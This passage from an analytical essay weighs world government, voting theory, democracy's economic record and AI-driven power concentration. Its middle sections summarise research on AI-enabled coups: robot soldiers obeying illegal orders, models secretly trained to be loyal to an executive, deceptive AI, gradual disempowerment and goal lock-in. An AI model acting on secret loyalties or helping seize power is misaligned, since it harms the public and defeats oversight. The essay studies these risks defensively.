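*Singleton* treats a lasting world tyranny as an existential risk in its own right, because it would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. If such a tyranny were as bad as extinction, a world government that cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 5% would be worth having only if it raised the chance of lasting tyranny by less than 15 percentage points. These figures are invented, and no one has reliable ones. *Singleton* also warns that a transparent world government could be safer than a secretive one and still not be safe enough.

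But preventing catastrophe doesn't require one government to decide everything. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle international disputes that could devastate civilisation. A global body could inspect weapons laboratories without having any say over taxes, religion or how people use distant galaxies. Its members could vote on when to act, which would avoid both the unilateralist's curse and the deadlock that vetoes can cause.

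Such a body would still need enough force to make any state comply. Bostrom acknowledges that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could also do this. Herd's objection to guardians applies here too, since whoever can disarm every state could then rule them. Several states could each supply part of the force, so that none could use all of it alone. If one state supplied it all, the limits on the body's power would last only as long as that state chose to respect them.

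## Finding and correcting mistakes

Any ruler would sometimes misjudge what was dangerous, even a world body whose only power was to prevent catastrophes. When many people share power, they can pool their judgements before deciding, so that individual errors cancel out. They can also remove leaders whose decisions turn out badly.

### Pooling judgements

In the example of the unilateralist's curse, each person had a 16% chance of misjudging a harmful action, and a majority vote among five cut the risk to 3%. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a general version of this result in 1785, now known as the jury theorem. It applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If an odd number of people n vote, and each has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that the majority is right is

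P = Σ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2

Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right. If p is above one half, P rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority vote among 101 of them is right about 84% of the time, and among 1,001 about 99.9%.

When voters are worse than chance, adding more of them hurts accuracy as much as it helps when they are better than chance. If each voter is right 45% of the time, a majority vote among 101 voters is right about 16% of the time. With 1,001 voters, that falls to about 0.1%, while a dictator who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

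Independence between voters is hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, they can still make the same mistake because they saw the same misleading evidence. Suppose the evidence is good three quarters of the time and misleading the rest of the time. Each voter has a 60% chance of being right when the evidence is good and a 40% chance when it is misleading. One voter is right 55% of the time overall, but the majority of a large group is right only when the evidence is good.

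| Voters | Independent errors | Evidence misleading a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 74% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 75% |

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem for cases like this, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In the example, though, nearly all the improvement comes from the first hundred voters. So pooling is a better argument for taking decisions away from one person than for extending them from a thousand people to everyone, unless the extra voters bring different evidence.

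### Whether diversity beats ability

People who think differently are less likely to share an error. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page went further and argued that a team chosen at random can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to think alike and so have less to add to each other's work.

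*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that meets the theorem's conditions. Four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The best solver can improve a to b and c to d, but can't improve b. A weaker solver can only improve b to c. Starting from a, the best solver stops at b, and so would any number of identical copies. If the best solver and the weaker one take turns, they go from a to b to c to d.

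In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs the extra condition that no two solutions have the same value. The result then follows almost directly from the assumptions that no solver always succeeds alone and that the whole pool always succeeds together. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, each matched to one face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick each solver at least once. If someone instead rolls the die 10,000 times and keeps the best fifty picks, they will almost certainly get fifty copies of the best solver, although a real employer can't hire the same person fifty times. The first group wins because it has the best solver and the five others as well.

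Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which a random group of ten search procedures did better than a group of the ten best out of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this result, but when she picked groups to be as diverse as possible, they did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

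What kind of group makes the best decisions seems to depend on the task. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, and ability matters more in hard technical problems. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. Many decisions about the long-run future would be of this kind.

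Hong and Page's theorem also assumes that everyone ranks the possible solutions in the same way. Citizens often disagree about which outcome would be better, so this assumption is a problem for the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who uses the theorem to argue for democracy.

### Removing those who err

Voters can notice that things are going badly without knowing which policy is best. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that people should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, rather than who should rule. He thought the great merit of democracy was that citizens could dismiss a government without bloodshed.

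To correct a mistake, people first have to notice it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a government that silences an opinion assumes that it cannot be wrong. The opinion might be true or partly true. Even if it is false, people who never hear it may forget the reasons for their own view.

Some invented figures show how much being able to remove rulers could help. Suppose one ruler in five is disastrous. If nobody can remove rulers, there is a 20% chance of disastrous rule for as long as the ruler lasts. Now suppose voters dismiss 80% of disastrous rulers and 20% of good ones at each election, and one replacement in five is disastrous. At each election, a disastrous ruler has a 64% chance of being replaced by a good one (0.8 × 0.8), and a good ruler has a 4% chance of being replaced by a disastrous one (0.2 × 0.2). In the long run, disastrous rulers are in office for 0.04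 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 6% of the time. If voters judged rulers correctly only 55% of the time, the figure would be about 17%. The calculation fails if a disastrous ruler can cancel the next election.

The best-known evidence for this kind of accountability comes from famines. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. India had a terrible famine in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, but none on that scale after independence. In China, close to 30 million people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961 while the government continued the policies that caused it.

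Sen gave two reasons for the difference. A government that faces elections and a critical press has a strong incentive to prevent famine, and a free press also reports where people are going hungry. Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests, and at the height of the famine the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. An honest superintelligence could have corrected that figure, as Herd argues about Khrushchev's meat, but the government would still have lacked the incentive that elections and a critical press create.

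Sen's claim depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy. Critics have pointed to severe food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen also stressed that India did badly at preventing ordinary hunger. He and Jean Drèze estimated that India's higher normal death rate caused as many extra deaths every eight years or so as China's famine had. Chronic malnutrition rarely makes headlines or brings down a government the way a famine can.

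### Democracy and economic growth

Economic growth gives a broader test of whether accountable governments do better. Dictatorships, like individual leaders, often fall during an economic slump, so a new democracy may be poor for reasons that have nothing to do with how it is governed. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, tried to separate the two using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Their main model is roughly

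yₜ = βDₜ + γ₁yₜ₋₁ + γ₂yₜ₋₂ + γ₃yₜ₋₃ + γ₄yₜ₋₄ + country effect + year effect + error

y is the logarithm of income per person, and D is 1 if the country is a democracy and 0 otherwise. The four earlier years of income control for the slump, and the country effect controls for lasting differences between countries. The long-run effect of democracy is β / (1 − γ₁ − γ₂ − γ₃ − γ₄). For example, if democracy raised income by 0.8% in the first year and the four γs added up to 0.96, the long-run gain would be 0.8% / 0.04 = 20%.

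Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% over 25 years. They got similar results when they modelled how past income affects a country's chance of becoming a democracy, and when they used regional waves of democratisation to predict which countries would change. But Acemoglu told MIT News that after five or six years, new democracies are not appreciably richer than nondemocracies.

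The true effect may be smaller. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found an average gain of about 10%. The result based on regional waves also stopped being statistically significant when he dropped between 3% and 7% of the observations.

*The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) reproduced Acemoglu and colleagues' long-run estimate of about 21%. The standard error is about 7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 35%. The estimate assumes that every economy adjusts at the same pace and that countries would have followed parallel paths without democratisation. The result depends heavily on the pace of adjustment. If the γs in the formula added up to 0.90 instead of 0.96, the same first-year gain of 0.8% would grow to only 8%.

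Research published by the Cato Institute suggests that democracies may grow faster because the United States, its allies and the United Nations treat them better, for instance by imposing sanctions on autocracies. A democratic world government would not get this benefit, because there would be no outside powers to favour it.

If democratic institutions themselves produce the benefit, accountability seems to be an important part of the reason. *How does democracy cause growth?* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2023) identified freedom of expression, clean elections and legislative checks on the executive as the main drivers.

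But sharing power only partly may be worse than not sharing it at all. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) compares democracies, autocracies and hybrid regimes, such as governments that hold elections but manipulate them, across about 170 countries between 1960 and 2024. It finds that hybrid regimes had about 20% lower income per person than either of the others. One explanation it cites is that rival elites each take what they can, while a secure autocrat takes less because he loses out if the whole economy shrinks. A world run by a few competing oligarchs might have the same problem.

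### The case for fewer deciders

Some autocracies have done very well economically. Singapore, governed by one party since 1959, is now among the richest countries in the world. South Korea and Taiwan industrialised under authoritarian governments before they became democracies, and China has had decades of rapid growth under the Communist Party. These successes show that a country can prosper without free elections, but not that it reliably will. Jones and Olken found that growth under autocrats depends heavily on who is in charge.

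The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people with more political knowledge should have more power, a system called epistocracy. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, and he thinks many of them treat politics the way fans treat sports. He discusses remedies such as an exam for voters or extra votes for the well informed. Mill also wanted to give educated people more votes.

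If eleven experts are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 92% of the time. A million ordinary voters, also making independent errors, would beat them if each were right 51% of the time, because their majority would almost always be right, but at 49% it would almost always be wrong. Brennan's case is therefore much stronger if voters' errors lean the same way than if they are random.

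Even if some people are better judges, someone has to identify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Estlund's objection that nobody can establish competence beyond reasonable doubt, so the people excluded could rightly object to being ruled by others. Whoever writes the exam could also use it to exclude opponents, as officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. And if nobody could dismiss an informed elite, there would still be no way to use Popper's remedy for its mistakes.

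### When everyone asks the same adviser

Advice from superintelligent AI could weaken Brennan's argument, because a voter who knew nothing about trade or medicine could ask an AI and vote as well as an expert. But if everyone asked the same AI, their votes could all reflect that AI's judgement.

Jury theorists have a model for this, in which each voter has some chance of copying an "opinion leader". Suppose the leader is an AI adviser that is right 90% of the time. A fraction c of voters follow it, and the rest judge independently, each with a 55% chance of being right. When the adviser is wrong, the share of correct votes in a very large electorate is

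0.55 × (1 − c)

This is less than half if c is above 1/11. So if just over 9% of voters follow the adviser, the majority is wrong whenever the adviser is wrong, even though nearly 91% think for themselves. Those independent voters are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so their correct votes don't outnumber their wrong votes by enough to offset the followers' wrong votes.

Whether the adviser improves decisions depends on how often the majority was right without it. If the voters' errors were independent, the adviser would lower the majority's accuracy from almost 100% to 90%. If misleading evidence had limited the majority to 75%, as in the earlier example, the adviser could raise it to 90%. But the remaining errors would all come from the adviser, and whoever trained it could introduce them deliberately.

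Several advisers would help if they made different mistakes. If voters divided equally among five advisers, each right 90% of the time and with independent errors, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. If half of each adviser's errors came from a flaw that all five shared, the majority would be right only about 95% of the time. Five companies that train their systems on much the same data may therefore offer less protection than five advisers whose errors are independent.

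Voters could also preserve different ideas by not all talking to each other. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated networks of people who shared what they knew. In the long run, the networks did best when people with similar knowledge were grouped together, because this preserved differences between groups. The simulation wasn't about AI, but it suggests that communities with their own AI advisers might discover more than a world that shares a single adviser.

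A bad AI adviser could be harder to remove than a bad minister, because people might ask the adviser itself how well it was doing. To check its answer, they would need evidence from another source, such as death rates collected by an independent office or an audit by a rival AI.

### When the disagreement is about values

In an example from Forethought, two sides disagree about euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Reliable facts could settle that dispute, but not one about values. People could also choose advisers whose different training and personalities pushed their views further apart.

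Pooling judgements helps only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Suppose one group wants to keep a star system as wilderness and another wants to fill it with cities. If neither use is objectively better, a vote shows only which group is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the correct answer could come from values a society shared before the vote, so it need not be a moral fact independent of human beings.

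If there are correct answers about values, voters could still make the same mistakes, because people in the same society learn many of the same moral beliefs. In a vote on slavery, including enslaved people would have helped much more than adding more slave owners, because enslaved people knew from experience what the others could ignore. But some of those who suffer from a decision can't say so. Forethought points out that humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, none of which can protest, and that people could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude.

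## Whether shared power can last

Voters can correct a mistake only if their rulers keep holding elections. Today soldiers, officials and taxpayers can refuse to cooperate with a president who cancels an election, but a ruler with machines to do these people's work might not need their cooperation.

### Why rulers have needed people

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, explains how a ruler's behaviour depends on the size of the winning coalition, meaning the supporters the ruler cannot do without. In a democracy this coalition may include about half of all voters, while a dictator may need only some generals, party bosses and relatives.

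A ruler with $1 billion to spend and a coalition of 100 supporters can give each one $10 million, which is more than most roads or schools would be worth to any of them. With a coalition of 10 million, the same money comes to $100 each, and the ruler can win more support by spending it on roads and schools that everyone uses. Members of a small coalition also tend to be loyal, because they would risk losing their place under a rival. If the rival would pick 100 supporters at random from 10,000 candidates, a member who helped the rival to power would have only a 1% chance of being picked.

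Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues wrote about human supporters. If machines did the fighting and governing, the coalition could shrink to the few people who controlled the machines, or even to the ruler alone, who would then not need to buy anyone's support.

Rulers also depend on people outside their coalition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that states have needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so an established democracy can survive losing this dependence. Even the richest oil state has needed human police and soldiers, so there has not yet been a government that could rule without anyone's cooperation.

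### Soldiers who never refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A head of state with an army of robots might be able to stage a coup without persuading anyone to take part.

In one of the report's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first. Some of the robots obey when he orders something illegal.

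The loyalty could also be secret. If AI systems did all the research at an AI company, its chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the army might eventually buy weapons with the same loyalty built in. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025, Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover, but auditors with weaker AI than the company's might miss a more sophisticated version.

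Someone with exclusive access to the best AI might not need the cooperation of the army. They could hack the army's robots or have factories secretly build a fleet of drones. Raising a private army has always taken many people and a long time, so somebody would have noticed and reported it.

Coup plotters wouldn't have to control every military unit. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, a hacker could use it to tell them all at the same time that the plotters had already won.

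A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI to seize power could easily lose that power to the AI, because they would have to trust it and would have few people left to keep it in check.

### One country outgrowing the rest

A country might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. In recent history, most economies have grown exponentially, so if one is eight times as large as another and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times as large. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), considers what would happen if AI and robots could do all human work. A country could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. He represents this with the equation

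Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output and t is time. The growth rate is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. The table shows two blocs that start with 60 and 40 units of output. With k at 0.001 per year, they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year.

| Years | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
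| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

Soon afterwards, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite under the equation, so the equation can apply only before growth reaches physical limits. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to leave the others behind. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, and Davidson thinks AI could bring the United States alone above that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

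An alliance that outgrew everyone else might not hold together. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the other 25. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could reassure the members, and that a single country's government could prevent a split.

Davidson is more worried about copying. The leading country has to invent new technology, while the others can buy a robot and take it apart. American companies could also make a lot of money by having their AI direct workers in existing German factories, but then Germany would have the new robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that made its own companies rich. He thinks a small group that had seized power might do that, and so might an American-led alliance determined to outgrow autocracies.

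A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected far fewer leaks once AI did all the research, because no human would know the secrets. That might protect research, but a customer could still learn secrets by taking a robot apart. The reader also thought that even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

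Even a huge lead might be temporary, since other countries could catch up once the leader had nothing left to invent. Claiming resources in space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system would still have most of the available energy after its rivals had matched its technology.

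Davidson thinks it is unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If a company had $1 trillion of factories and robots that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, while everyone else would have about $400 trillion. With yearly doubling, the company would have only $1.7 trillion by then. Davidson had estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AI matched human workers. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had greatly improved itself first.

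### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power even if nobody tried to take it from them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies will hand more and more decisions to AI because those that don't will lose business to competitors that do. Governments will feel the same pressure from rival states. About 60% of US output now goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so businesses need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what the economy produces.

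Each loss of influence could make the next harder to prevent. Voters might ask for a share of the profits from AI, but the companies could use those profits to lobby against them. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to voters. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. People could be richer than ever and still have little say. In a worse case, AI systems could outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

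A few owners would gain the lost influence if the AI systems obeyed them, but no human would gain it if the systems pursued goals that nobody had chosen. Developers could also sway ministers through the AI systems that advise them, just as they could sway voters. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls developers' early design choices "foundational imprints" because they can leave lasting traces in later models.

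But Jedlička doubts that societies would lose power without resisting. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as passive. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the textile workers did. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps protecting workers more than the United States does.

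His objections make a smooth, worldwide decline less likely, but they don't show that people would win. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works because employers need the strikers, so it would lose its force once AI could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments stop unrest before it spreads. Differences between countries would protect people only if the more cautious countries could keep up, and Davidson's model suggests that the fastest to automate might outgrow them.

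### Building refusal into the machines

If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who can now stand in a ruler's way, it could be designed to refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Independent auditors would have full access to the training data to look for hidden loyalties, and security would have to be strong enough to stop even a company's own executives from inserting them. Under these safeguards, no single official would be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and legislators and oversight bodies would have access to AI as good as the executive's.

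One difficulty is deciding which orders are illegal. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about the law, and a leader could use a skilled AI lawyer to give military robots a plausible legal reason to obey. But robots that refused orders too readily would be useless in a war.

Forethought also wants armies to develop their weapons with AI from several independent companies. Whether this helps depends on how many robots a coup needs. If each supplier has a 10% chance of having a secret loyalty, an army with one supplier has a 10% chance of being compromised. If three suppliers each provide a third of the robots and a coup needs two thirds of them, the risk is at most 2.8%, the chance that at least two suppliers are compromised. If a coup needs only one third, the risk rises to 27%, the chance that at least one supplier is compromised. Using several suppliers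 therefore makes a country safer only if the loyal robots would intervene against the others.

By 2026, some of these ideas had become company policy. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January forbids them to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But the document covers only general-access models, so a specialised military model could follow other rules. Governments may also resist restrictions written by companies, as the US government did with Anthropic's.

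AI laws leave gaps where a coup would be most dangerous. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but its definition of these risks doesn't mention coups. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

Forethought expects safeguards to help even though a determined leader could remove many of them, because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Leaders also have reason to support rules that protect them from one another when they don't know who will be able to stage a coup.

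### Why a regime might never end

Past dictatorships gave way partly because dictators died. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that the Soviet Union and China both became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died and successors with different ideas took over. Longer lives could remove this weakness, and better surveillance could help a ruler find disloyal subordinates. Under a world government, people would also have no freer countries for comparison. Caplan's personal guess was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

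Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go further in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that it could let an institution pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument has three steps:

- The institution stores its goals in the form of an AI that can judge new situations. It keeps many copies in different places and uses error correction to repair damage to the data.
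- It gives every essential job to AI systems that share these goals. If a system's goals might have drifted as it learned, the institution consults a fresh copy of the original.
- It uses its economic and military dominance to stop anyone else from building a rival institution, acquiring weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space.

The institution could also ask several copies with different experiences and follow the majority, which would reduce random drift just as voting reduces random error. But some drift might be systematic, changing all the copies in the same way. A cautious institution could respond by forbidding the kinds of reasoning that might change its goals, even if that halted progress in philosophy.

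They claim only that such an institution is feasible. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI goals reliably enough, and people might not want to create something they could never change. Holden Karnofsky, who relied on the idea in a series of essays on why this century may be the most important, later called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That would rule out permanent lock-in, but a tyranny could still last a billion years.

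In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how people could make their values last without building such an institution. Stalin might have had himself copied, so that every soldier, police officer and member of the Politburo was a copy of him. A ruler could also design citizens who sincerely loved the regime, and would then not need to watch them. Even in a free society, parents who could choose their children's values might pass on their own, so that each generation no longer questioned the last. Believers might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith.

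MacAskill estimates that the variance in how good the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power. On this view, far more will be settled this century than in most others, though a great deal will remain open.

A regime doesn't need all these technologies when it begins. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of secure power gives rulers time to find ways to extend it. For example, a government might have a 20% chance of losing power in its first decade. If the risk stayed at 20% per decade, the government would have an 11% chance of lasting a century. If research halved the risk each decade, it would have about a 65% chance of never losing power.

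### Democracy over the very long run

A simple model shows how much the ability to recover from dictatorship matters. Each year, a democracy has a chance a of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a chance b of becoming a democracy. If x is the chance that a country is democratic this year, its chance next year is

x × (1 − a) + (1 − x) × b

In the long run, x settles where losses and gains balance, which is where ax = b(1 − x), so x = b / (a + b). The table follows a country that starts as a democracy, with a at 1%.

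| Yearly chance of recovery (b) | Democratic after 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.01% | 61% | 37% | 2% | 1% |

The results differ little after 50 years, so people could live in the more dangerous world for decades without noticing. But a country that almost never recovers will spend nearly all of the long run as a dictatorship, even though its democracy is no more likely to break down in any given year. If its yearly chance of recovery (b) is 0.01%, it would have to lower its yearly chance of breakdown (a) to 0.005%, or one breakdown per 20,000 years of democracy, to be democratic two thirds of the time.

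The model assumes that both chances stay the same, but AI could change them. Dictators who never died and soldiers who never refused orders would lower b, the chance that a dictatorship ends. AI that guarded elections could lower a, the chance that a democracy breaks down. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that liberal democracy may need some of the same stability that AI could give dictatorships. If b were zero, any constant chance of breakdown would eventually end democracy for good.

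One response is to have AI enforce a democratic constitution permanently. MacAskill explains that people could reload the original AI whenever the constitution's meaning was disputed, much as if Americans could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. But the constitution those two helped create protected slavery, and an AI that enforced it might have protected slavery forever. It would be safer to lock in only free elections and let voters change everything else, including who can vote. Even then, the AI would need a definition of a free election, and the people who wrote it might get it wrong.

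### Whether a world democracy would survive

Whether one democratic state could govern the whole world without becoming a tyranny is partly an empirical question. The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi tried to answer it in *The Universal Republic* (2024). He summarises his method in *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, published by Democracy Without Borders.

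He began with several decades of data on nearly 200 countries, including their wealth, inequality, religions, languages and ethnic groups, and whether their democracies survived. He trained a machine-learning algorithm to find the combinations of features that best predicted survival. Then he applied the resulting models to a hypothetical state containing everyone on Earth. They predicted that it would have a rather high chance of remaining democratic in the long run, similar to the average for countries that had been democratic at some point since 1900.

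This is good evidence against the view that the world is too unequal or too diverse for democracy, but much weaker evidence about a world transformed by AI. Every country in the data had foreign neighbours, and every government depended on human workers and soldiers. Since these conditions never varied, no algorithm could learn from the data what would happen without them.

No foreign power could invade a world state or sponsor a coup in it, so democracy would be less likely to break down. But if it did break down, no free country could shelter exiles, impose sanctions or show people an alternative, so recovery would be less likely too. In the two-state model, the chance of breakdown (a) and the chance of recovery (b) would both fall, and democracy's long-run share would depend on which fell by the larger proportion. If a fell from 1% to 0.5% while b fell from 2% to 0.1%, the share would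 drop from two thirds to one sixth.

Shared power would lose another protection if governments no longer needed human labour. With today's technology, if the elected leaders of a world state cancelled an election, millions of officials and soldiers could refuse to cooperate. If machines did those jobs, the result would depend on whether they obeyed the leaders or the constitution.

Matching the average national democracy is also a low standard for a government with no other to replace it. A democracy with a 1% chance of breaking down each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century uninterrupted. Koenig-Archibugi's comparison would therefore be most reassuring if a world state divided control of its forces among several independent bodies, so that the rest could reverse a breakdown in one.

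### What to decide now and what to leave open

The prospect of lock-in gives people a reason to put off large decisions, such as which moral views should shape distant galaxies, until they know more. But waiting is safe only if nobody can impose their own choice by force in the meantime.

Imagine that people have a 50% chance of choosing well today and would have an 80% chance after twenty years of reflection. Each year there is a chance r that someone seizes power and ends any hope of a good choice. The chance of choosing well after the delay is

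0.8 × (1 − r)²⁰

At a yearly risk of 1%, this is 65%, so waiting is better. At 5%, it is 29%, and deciding at once would be better. The two options are equally good when the yearly risk is about 2.3%.

A lower discount rate makes waiting more worthwhile, so rules against seizing power need to come early. Workers and soldiers can insist on such rules while rulers still need them, but may have no way to do so later. Rules for space also need to come early. If governments put off agreeing on who could claim the solar system, a country with a temporary lead could take most of it before talks began. A temporary ban on claims, enforced by inspections, would let governments postpone the division without giving the resources to whoever arrived first.

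Forethought's *Better Futures* lists ways to keep our options open: preventing autocracy, governing space, making explicitly temporary commitments, and slowing the explosion in AI capabilities. Slowing down would give people more time to work out good rules, but if only the cautious developers did so, the least cautious would take the lead. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the Forethought essay that discusses these proposals, says that they are not deeply vetted.

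Temporary commitments can also fail. If countries gave an emergency government power for ten years, it might use that time to develop the means to stay for fifty. An expiry date would bind it only if other people controlled enough of the armed forces, and of the AI that ran them, to make it leave.

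## Whether people are owed a say even under a good ruler

Imagine a woman who controls a loyal superintelligence and, through it, every army on Earth. Everyone she rules is healthy and rich, and people can say, believe and do what they like as long as they don't hurt others. She holds no elections, and nobody can remove her. Suppose also that her character will never change, which sets aside doubts about whether rulers stay benevolent.

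Philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with a good ruler giving her subjects no say. If only results matter, sharing power is a safeguard against bad rule, and a good enough ruler would make it unnecessary. But if people have a right to a say, her subjects have a complaint however well she treats them.

### Judging rule by its results

The philosopher Richard Arneson is an instrumentalist, meaning he judges a form of government entirely by its consequences. *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (Arneson 2019) illustrates this with five strangers stuck high on a mountain who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers. The other two know nothing about mountains but demand an equal vote because the choice of route affects everyone equally.

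Arneson sides with the experienced three, even if they have to impose their decisions by force. A vote gives people power over others as well as over themselves. He thinks nobody has a right to that power if their participation would make decisions worse and cause other people serious, avoidable harm. He reaches the same conclusion when he imagines a mountain so tall that the five spend their whole lives climbing down it.

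Arneson argues that experts wouldn't have a right to rule just because they might write better laws. Voting could make people more public-spirited, so they could live better under a democracy even if its laws were worse. In that case he would favour democracy, as he does for most countries today.

Arneson's closest example to the benevolent ruler is a one-party state that follows John Rawls's theory of justice in everything except political rights. Its citizens have free speech, freedom of religion, protection from arbitrary arrest and fair opportunities, and economic inequalities must benefit the worst off, but only the party holds power. He thinks such a state could be the right choice if a democracy would do worse at meeting the theory's other requirements. By the same standard, the benevolent ruler wrongs nobody unless a feasible alternative would have better results.

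The climbers all want to reach the bottom alive, and the experts have a record of getting people there. Citizens, however, disagree about what society should aim for, and nobody has a record of governing distant galaxies. Arneson admits that we have no idea how to test who is good at recognising justice. His view therefore gives a would-be ruler little justification for taking over, but it still implies that people who did have such a good ruler would have no complaint.

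### A master who never interferes

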